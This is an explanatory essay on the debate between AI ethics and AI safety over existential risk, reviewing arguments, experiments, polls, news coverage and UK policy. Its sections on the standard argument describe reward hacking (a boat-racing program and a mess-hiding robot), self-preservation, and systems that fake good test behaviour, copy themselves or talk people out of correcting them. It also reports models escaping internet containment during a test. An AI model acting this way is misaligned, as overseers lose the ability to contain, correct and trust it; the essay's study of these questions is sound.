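# Should existential risk from AI be taken as given? The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

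## What is the dispute, and who is party to it?

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence fall roughly into two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety focuses on preventing accidents, misuse and catastrophe involving highly capable AI systems. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems that companies and governments already use. Many AI safety researchers start from the premise that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. Many AI ethics researchers reply that this premise has weak support, that it suits the companies building the technology, and that it draws attention away from harms AI is doing now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of low-paid workers.

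The dispute is years old, but it returned to the front pages in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher still at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent (Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were urging a slowdown. Lennard, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), saw this as a convenient way for executives to avoid talking about data centres and AI weapons. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), called the claims overblown and said the real story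 was regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it. In November Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, complained that doomsday hype was "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats (Mills, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, 2026).

The split does not follow the usual political lines. Lennard's column ran in The Intercept, a left-wing outlet. The same day, The Nation, also left-wing, published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), whose subtitle advised readers to be afraid and regulate aggressively.

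### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning in 2002. He later defined it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's narrower definition, which covers only human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

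Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) further divides existential catastrophes into three kinds. In the first, everyone dies. In the second, civilisation collapses so badly that the survivors can never rebuild it. In the third, people live on, perhaps in large numbers, under an order they would not choose and cannot escape, such as a dictatorship that uses machines to watch everyone and no longer depends on human soldiers who could refuse to shoot. A permanent loss of control to AI systems would also belong to the third kind.

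These definitions set a very high bar by requiring permanence. A war that killed a billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not meet them if the survivors could recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes evidence that AI could cause severe disruption from evidence for the stronger claim that it could end humanity or its prospects.

That gap appears whenever people argue from incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon gave the breach as one reason for speaking out. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be the more attainable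 place to start. He declined to predict the future and granted that alignment looks much harder than security work. The breach is good evidence that developers can fail to contain their models, but without further argument it is weak evidence about extinction.

### The standard argument

Bostrom, Ord and others have made that argument at length, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists their books among the standard statements of it. The argument has four steps.

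The argument for existential risk begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go with finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and rammed other boats, but it outscored human players without completing the course. Safety researchers worry that the same gap between what designers ask for and what they mean will turn up in systems that run laboratories or write most of the world's software. With large language models the difficulty is different because nobody writes the goal down. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour looks right, and developers cannot reliably predict what the model will aim at in situations the training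 never covered. Researchers call a system misaligned when its aims differ from what its developers intended.

The next step in the argument is that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and to gather resources. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gives the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for a huge range of purposes. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, even in a system with no malice or survival instinct.

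Capability may also grow fast. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did it better than people could design an even better machine, which could design another. That process would end in superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If it took only months, society would have little chance to learn from milder failures along the way.

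The last step is that a misaligned system might resist correction. Engineers normally switch off a faulty machine and repair it. But a misaligned system that could model its own situation would have a reason to prevent this, because the repair would change its goal. It might behave well during tests, copy itself elsewhere, or talk people out of intervening. If it were capable enough to succeed, humans would have lost control, and could go extinct as a side effect of the system using land, energy and materials for something else.

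Some versions of the argument don't need every step. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), relies less than others on a sudden leap in capability, tries to avoid assuming that an AI system maximises some mathematical quantity, and focuses on the worry that AI will seek power. He also sets the argument out as a list of premises and gives each a probability, so doubters can at least say which probabilities they think are too high. He admits that the numbers are subjective and the premises imprecise.

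Misuse is a separate risk that remains even if alignment succeeds perfectly. An obedient AI could help a small group design a pathogen, or help a government make itself impossible to remove. Some people who reject the idea that AI will escape human control still take misuse very seriously. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expresses less fear of AI killing humanity than of people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another. Most such harm would not be existential in Ord's sense, and AI ethics researchers already study much of it.

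### Two communities, two starting points

AI safety began with people thinking about machines that did not yet exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten superhuman AI, but within a few years he had concluded that such an AI would be lethal unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to that problem, and Yudkowsky's essays gained a following online. Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, developed the same concerns in academic work. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a wide public, and readers including Elon Musk recommended it.

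Engineers came to AI safety through a different concern, accidents in ordinary machine learning systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei (now head of Anthropic), Chris Olah and colleagues, describes five kinds of accident, using a cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase in its way. It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, if its reward depended on seeing no mess, or learn about electrical sockets by trying a wet mop on one. The other two problems are how to supervise a system when people can give it only limited feedback, and how to keep it reliable in conditions unlike its training. The paper mentions misaligned superintelligence mainly to set it aside, on the grounds that researchers can discuss accidents productively without it and that extreme scenarios invite vague speculation. AI safety researchers have disputed ever since whether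 existential risk defines their field.

AI ethics, by contrast, grew out of measurements of products on sale. For "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph of their face. They assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin type. The worst program misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, a gap that an average accuracy figure would hide.

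Buolamwini and Gebru presented the work at the first meeting of a conference now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), which became the field's main gathering.

A year later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of an algorithm that US hospitals used to pick out patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the American health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a different prediction target and cut the bias by 84 percent. When AI ethics researchers talk about real harms, they have in mind results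 like this one, where the victims and the cause could be identified and a repair was available.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, brought AI ethics into open conflict with the industry. The paper dealt with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It warned about the energy they consume and the prejudices in the text that developers scrape from the web to train them. It also warned that fluent output leads readers to see a mind where there is only a statistical recombination of words, hence the parrots in the title. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team at the time, and both lost their jobs in the months around the paper's publication. Google said Gebru had resigned, but she said she had been fired. Many in AI ethics concluded that companies welcome research on AI's dangers until it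 concerns their own products.

Harms of this sort have continued. In October 2025 an AI gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a firearm. Security staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal missed the cancellation and asked for help, and police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the teenager. The incident involved a mediocre classifier and people who acted on its output, not superhuman ability. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues more broadly that exaggerating what AI can do encourages armies and hospitals to rely on it before it is ready, which would mean that talk of godlike machines adds to the present danger.

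### The break of 2023

For some years the two communities mostly left each other alone. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in March 2023 a group of researchers and executives called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Their open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. It raised propaganda and lost jobs alongside nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its list of supporting research began with "Stochastic Parrots", followed by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

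Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter's sensible proposals were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype". They said it left out the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time, which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later included in the acronym TESCREAL. They also objected to talk of "digital minds" because, they argued, it shifts responsibility from the companies onto the software. One footnote in the letter gave eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused. Gebru and colleagues pointed out that eugenics was a real practice that had already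 caused harm.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Mitchell objected to "treating a lot of questionable ideas as a given". Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that short-term and long-term risks both deserve serious attention. Tegmark was denying any wish to neglect present harms, which does not fully answer Mitchell's objection to an assumption and the priorities that came with it.

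The Statement on AI Risk, published on 30 May, is one sentence long. It calls for the world to make reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "a global priority", and names pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of the same order. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the harms people already feel need addressing too, but newspapers printed the statement, which did not mention those harms. Within a month, an editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Later studies of co-authorship found few links between AI ethics and AI safety.

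### Four things "given" can mean

Mitchell's phrase covers at least four claims, and much of the dispute comes from people attacking one while their opponents defend another.

1. The risk is real: there is a chance worth worrying about that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.
2. The risk outranks other harms, so it should get money and attention first.
3. The risk defines AI safety, so work that does not reduce it belongs to some other field.
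4. Lawmakers should build AI regulation around it, aiming first at the most capable future systems.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, except that giving the risk priority requires believing its probability is above zero. Someone who thinks the risk is real can still deny that it should come first. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, had argued that AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change without ever reaching human-level intelligence. Dori-Hacohen thus accepted that the risk is real, though for an unusual reason, but told Reuters that very important non-existential risks were not getting the "Hollywood-level attention", which is a complaint about priority.

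The claim that existential risk defines AI safety is also independent of the other claims. A critic can agree that it does and object to the field for that reason. An engineer can think extinction is the most important problem in the world and still regard work on keeping a cleaning robot from breaking a vase as good safety research.

Differences in time frame also make the dispute harder to judge. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI poses many real risks but dismisses the prospect of human extinction by 2030. Someone could agree with him and still have some worry about 2060. Hubinger estimated the chance at above 10 percent over a decade, which is horrifying but still compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive. Marcus and Hubinger do disagree, though by less than the headlines suggest.

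The signatories of the 2023 statement claimed less than their critics often suppose. They said that the risk of extinction from AI is real and should be *a* global priority, and they compared it to pandemics and nuclear war. They did not rank extinction above discrimination or propose a law. Critics can fairly answer that attention is limited, and that a statement with those signatures will draw a large share of it however modestly it is worded. Researchers can measure whether this happens in practice.

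The positions overlap most on law. The signatories of the pause letter wanted watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. Gebru and colleagues rejected the letter's picture of the future almost entirely, but they had called for watermarking two years earlier. They also wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products put out.

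## Does talk of extinction make people care less about present harms?

Gebru, Mollick and the *Nature* editorial all make versions of the distraction argument, that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell of "Stochastic Parrots"), told *El País* in 2024 that the focus on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". People usually make the argument about that briefly, in an interview or opinion column, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

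### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected statements like these and rebuilt them as an argument with two premises. The first premise lists four effects of talking about existential risk:

1. Hype about AI grows, and so does investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
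3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders aim their bills at future AI systems.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the team isn't neutral. But the reconstruction is fair to the critics, and readers can check the reasoning.

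Even if companies and legislators do behave this way, which is a question about lobbying, budgets and bills, distraction follows only if attention is a fixed sum, so that whatever one danger gains another must lose. Swoboda and colleagues deny that this always holds. They argue, for example, that more investment in AI could fund work on both kinds of risk, and that rules against current harms may also make a later catastrophe less likely. They add that existential risk is such a broad subject that people who take it up end up examining many different dangers. Their evidence is thin, though. They rely on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics, judged by Google searches, had grown or held steady while extinction was in the news. That shows interest in the two can rise together, but not what would have happened to AI ethics if nobody had mentioned extinction.

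They also concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about biased models might spend money on removing prejudice and abuse from training data, which someone worried about misaligned superintelligence might consider a waste. If both draw on the same budget, funding one priority leaves less for the other.

Extinction and present harms compete for space on a front page, a parliamentary committee's time and a foundation's annual budget, because each of these is fixed. Public worry has no such limit, just as someone who learns that a car has bad brakes doesn't usually worry less about its tyres.

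The four effects in the reconstruction concern investors, executives, companies and politicians, and none depends on what the general public thinks. But many critics believe the public is affected too. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, and Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, for the view that the takeover story diverts "public and regulatory attention" from the concentration of economic and computing power. The claim about public attention is easier to test than the one about regulatory attention, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested it.

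### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, then 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

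Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines, which were originally real, in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in the outlets' tone or politics wouldn't affect the results.

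Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated what Hoes and Gilardi call capability, which is how likely AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. The researchers realised that this wording mixed up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

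The extinction headlines worked, in the sense that people who read them rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. For the distraction argument, what matters is how the same headlines changed people's ratings of *immediate* risks:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
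|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if P is below 0.05. Testing dozens of hypotheses will produce a few low values by chance, so the last column corrects for the number of tests. Six of the seven estimates are positive, meaning that people who had just read about extinction rated present harms as slightly more of a problem. Only one estimate, an increase, is clearly still significant after the correction.

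The exception came in the second study, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P of 0.051, just above the conventional threshold. This is still some evidence, since a nearly identical result of 0.049 would have counted as a finding. The direction also makes sense, because a biased hiring program may well seem less serious when compared with human extinction. If the paper had stopped there, critics could reasonably have claimed partial support.

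In the third study, the same measure moved 0.11 points in the opposite direction, a change well within the range of chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.3 points, so this result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42. However, the third study wasn't an exact repeat of the second. Half the people in the second study were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while people in the third study rated them all. The drop may have been due to chance, or it may appear only under some conditions, but it was found in only one study, and the larger third study didn't find it.

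Hoes and Gilardi also found that people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The University of Zurich's press release on the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reported this as people worrying much more about present risks. That slightly overstates the finding, because a person can think extinction much less likely than job losses and still worry about it more. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, which is surprising when one of them is the death of everyone. The scale may not have let them rate extinction any higher, or they may not have taken the scenario literally.

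### Beyond a single sitting

Some critics accepted the result. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, had made the distraction argument. When the paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

Others have good reasons to remain unconvinced. The experiment measured how five headlines affected people in one session, but critics worry about years of films, bestsellers and interviews. A small effect that fades overnight could become large if people hear such warnings every day. People could also grow bored of the warnings, and a single session can't show which would happen.

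A subtler problem is that the control group read nothing, so the estimates show only what happens when extinction stories are added to what a person already knows. If space in the news is scarce, though, each extinction story replaces another story, such as one about a biased hospital algorithm. Readers who missed that story wouldn't become less worried about biased algorithms, because they would never have heard of them.

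Ratings also let people raise everything at once. Nobody in the main comparison had to divide a budget, or choose which of two bills a legislature should take up first, and those are the situations where attention really is limited. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the earlier studies to rank outcomes and to say whether they supported various AI policies, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis uses the three ratings. And the participants were members of the public on a survey website. Editors, grant-makers and ministers may respond differently, since choosing between subjects is their job. (Effects on laws and funding need evidence from laws and funding.)

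Hoes puts the conclusion more carefully than her paper's title does. She says that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The results support that weaker claim.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience answered the same questions before and after an hour's discussion, a stronger exposure than five headlines. At the event, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book co-written with Yudkowsky. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions. About 180 people were present, and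 the results cover the 89 who could be matched across both surveys.

After the talk, the average estimate of the probability of human extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median answer moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range, but this exaggerates the change because the ranges are so wide. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

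Estimates changed most among the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject before. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, though two people are too few to support a conclusion.

Kestin and Soares point out that the respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and that they were told to assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote it. In 2023, machine learning researchers gave a median answer of 5 percent to a similar question that didn't include the assumption about companies.

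The survey doesn't test the distraction argument, because Kestin and Soares asked nothing about present harms. They did ask whether people agreed with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent. But the statement doesn't set extinction against present harms, so people could agree with it without becoming less concerned about those harms. A question about discrimination or surveillance would have shown whether people who became more frightened of extinction also became less concerned about anything else.

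### What Americans said they feared in autumn 2026

The September 2026 warnings gave the public the repeated exposure that the experiments lacked. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If talk of extinction makes people worry less about other harms, it was likely to do so then.

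There is little sign that talk of extinction made people care less about present harms. In August, before the warnings, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported that Americans' main fear about AI was that it would replace jobs. In October, about eight in ten told the polling centre AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Most also rated limiting environmental harm as highly important. A truck driver from Minnesota expressed both fears in one interview, bringing up *The Terminator* but naming job losses, including his own, as his first concern.

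Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives was 53 percent, little changed since March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who say AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 percent in a month, a change within the margin of error. Neither poll shows everyday worries shrinking while the news is full of talk of extinction.

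Quinnipiac also made people choose between concerns, which the Zurich experiments mostly did not. Asked which concerned them more, 52 percent picked humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent picked autonomous AI agents harming humanity. The two answers don't correspond neatly to present and existential risk, since a person with an engineered virus could do existential damage. But the split does show that a public alarmed about extinction doesn't agree that autonomous AI is the main danger.

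Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covered Chapman University's annual survey of fears, in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism. These fears are mostly about society now or in a few years.

The polls have a serious gap, because the present harms they cover are mainly ones that anybody might suffer, especially losing a job. The harms that led to the field of AI ethics tend to fall on smaller groups, whose members often don't know they have been harmed. The Black patients in Obermeyer's study had no way of knowing that an algorithm had underestimated how ill they were. Concern about discrimination could collapse while concern about jobs held steady, and these polls would not show it.

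### What newspapers print

In November 2026, Mollick argued that if the panic settles on AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to talk about anything else. His complaint was about the conversation, not about what individuals believe. He told Mills that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that he was also worried about a thousand other things that were already going to happen. He wanted policies that encourage employers to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them, and he wanted people to discuss how AI is damaging schools but could also become a tutor for every child. He also wanted them to think about improvements to health care more modest than curing cancer. He thought journalists spent too little time on workers and managers, and that "it's all tech people talk".

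Unlike Gebru, Mollick accepts the risk, but he objects to how much attention it gets. He also differs from her in thinking that some of the neglected news is good. Counting articles could test his claim, but an experiment on readers can't.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured how often English-language news from 27 countries covered different negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles describing such effects and sort the effects into six categories. An article could fall into more than one. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent, even though the period included the pause letter and the extinction statement,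 while discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 percent. Environmental effects were the least covered of the six categories, at 1.86 percent.

These numbers are rough. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and GPT-4o made a fair number of mistakes. But only very large errors could turn 7 percent into a majority.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, covers six countries over the same years with a different list of categories, which GPT-4o handled much better. In American outlets, 37.3 percent of articles on AI's negative effects dealt with socioeconomic and environmental harm, 31.1 percent with misuse, 20.2 percent with discrimination and toxic content, and 20 percent with the safety and failures of AI systems. The last category doesn't measure extinction talk, because left-leaning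 outlets' stories in it were mostly about chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote about humanity's annihilation. Right-leaning outlets also wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones did, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives, or Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour. A high count for discrimination therefore doesn't necessarily mean more coverage of the kind of bias documented in "Gender Shades".

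Total coverage of AI risk has also grown, which counts against the idea that attention is a fixed sum. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched the *Wall Street Journal* for articles containing both an AI term and a risk term. Their share of everything the newspaper published rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, about a 25-fold increase. A kind of AI harm could lose half its share of that coverage and still get many times more than before. Something else in the newspaper presumably lost space, but not necessarily another problem with AI.

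Shen then matched the recurring themes in these articles to privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and socioeconomic harm. No theme matched discrimination or the safety of AI systems, the category that would include loss of control. This is perhaps unsurprising in a business newspaper, but the two communities have spent years accusing each other of taking all the attention, and neither had it in the *Wall Street Journal*. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, similarly found more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures.

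The counts don't cover the months Mollick was complaining about. The two international studies stop in October 2024, and Shen's stops in December 2025. Existential risk almost certainly took up far more than 7 percent of AI coverage in September 2026, so Mollick may have been right about that autumn even if the critics in 2023 were wrong about the coverage then.

There is also some evidence that coverage of particular harms has fallen. The OECD, which tracks press reports of AI incidents, says in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news. That could as easily reflect more stories about product launches and investment as more stories about extinction. TIME reported that accounts of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. The categories that rose were people using AI to scam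 victims or spread disinformation, up eightfold since 2022, and harms to chatbot users, including cases of apparent psychosis. If discrimination is being crowded out of the news, these present harms seem more likely than extinction to be the cause.

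## Has existential risk displaced present harms in law and policy?

Surveys like Hoes and Gilardi's can't show whether attention to extinction risk has displaced attention to discrimination in law and policy, because governments can neglect a problem that nearly everyone worries about. If displacement has happened, it should show up in agendas, budgets, staffing and statutes. It is hard to prove even there, because new spending on catastrophic risk displaces work on fairness only if that work would otherwise have received the money.

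### The summit at Bletchley Park

The critics' best-known example is the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published beforehand, defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms of any kind from AI, whether to one person or a whole country. But it limited the summit mainly to two dangers, misuse (for example, help with a biological attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. It said the government did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought these were best handled by existing international bodies and national policies.

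More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity. The signatories extended well beyond AI ethics researchers and included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American union federations. The Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* mainly objects that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". UNI Global Union, another signatory, highlighted the letter's objection to speculation about "remote" existential risks from systems built by the companies now trying to shape the rules. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale.

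The agenda largely supports the critics. Of the four roundtables on risks, three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered everything else AI might do to society, from elections to inequality. The chairs' summaries, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), are less one-sided than the agenda. The loss-of-control group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody could yet rule out such a risk from future ones. The society group reported "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". In its closing statement, though, the UK government singled out the dangers from the other three roundtables as "particularly pressing". *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise judged that the meeting had moved long-term risks to the front of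 the discussion.

Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it with climate summits, which deal with global warming and leave habitat loss to others. An engineered pandemic crosses borders in a way that a biased hiring program in Leeds does not, but companies sell the same hiring and face-analysis software all over the world, so discrimination is an international problem too. The defence also depends on a promise that somebody else would deal with the rest.

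### How two institutes lost the word "safety"

Sunak's government also set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and on 14 February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work wouldn't change. Yet in its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start, but according to The Independent, Sunak had promised that it would research everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

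The institute still covered some present harms after the change. It gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the interior ministry on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Fraud was also on its list. The government dropped the harms that concern civil-rights lawyers and kept or added those that concern the police and the intelligence services.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was handling bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also kept loss of control on the institute's agenda, warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among those alarmed by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply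 concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticized the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, warning that AI models used in national security are themselves open to attack.

Kyle's letter repeats the division of labour from Bletchley, and the funding for that division was lopsided. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, which the government launched in October 2023, offered up to £400,000 in total. The taskforce that grew into the institute had started that year with £100 million. The government also spent money on fairness outside this competition, and testing the largest models is expensive, but a 250-fold difference is hard to explain by computing costs alone. This is probably the best budgetary evidence the critics have, but it doesn't show that the £100 million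 would have gone to fairness if nobody had worried about catastrophe. The government might have spent it on hospitals or AI start-ups instead.

The promise has since become harder to check because the government has scrapped Kyle's old department, which was supposed to be looking after bias. It announced the decision in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). AI policy and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, while online safety went to the culture ministry. The institute survived with a mission to study the risks of advanced AI.

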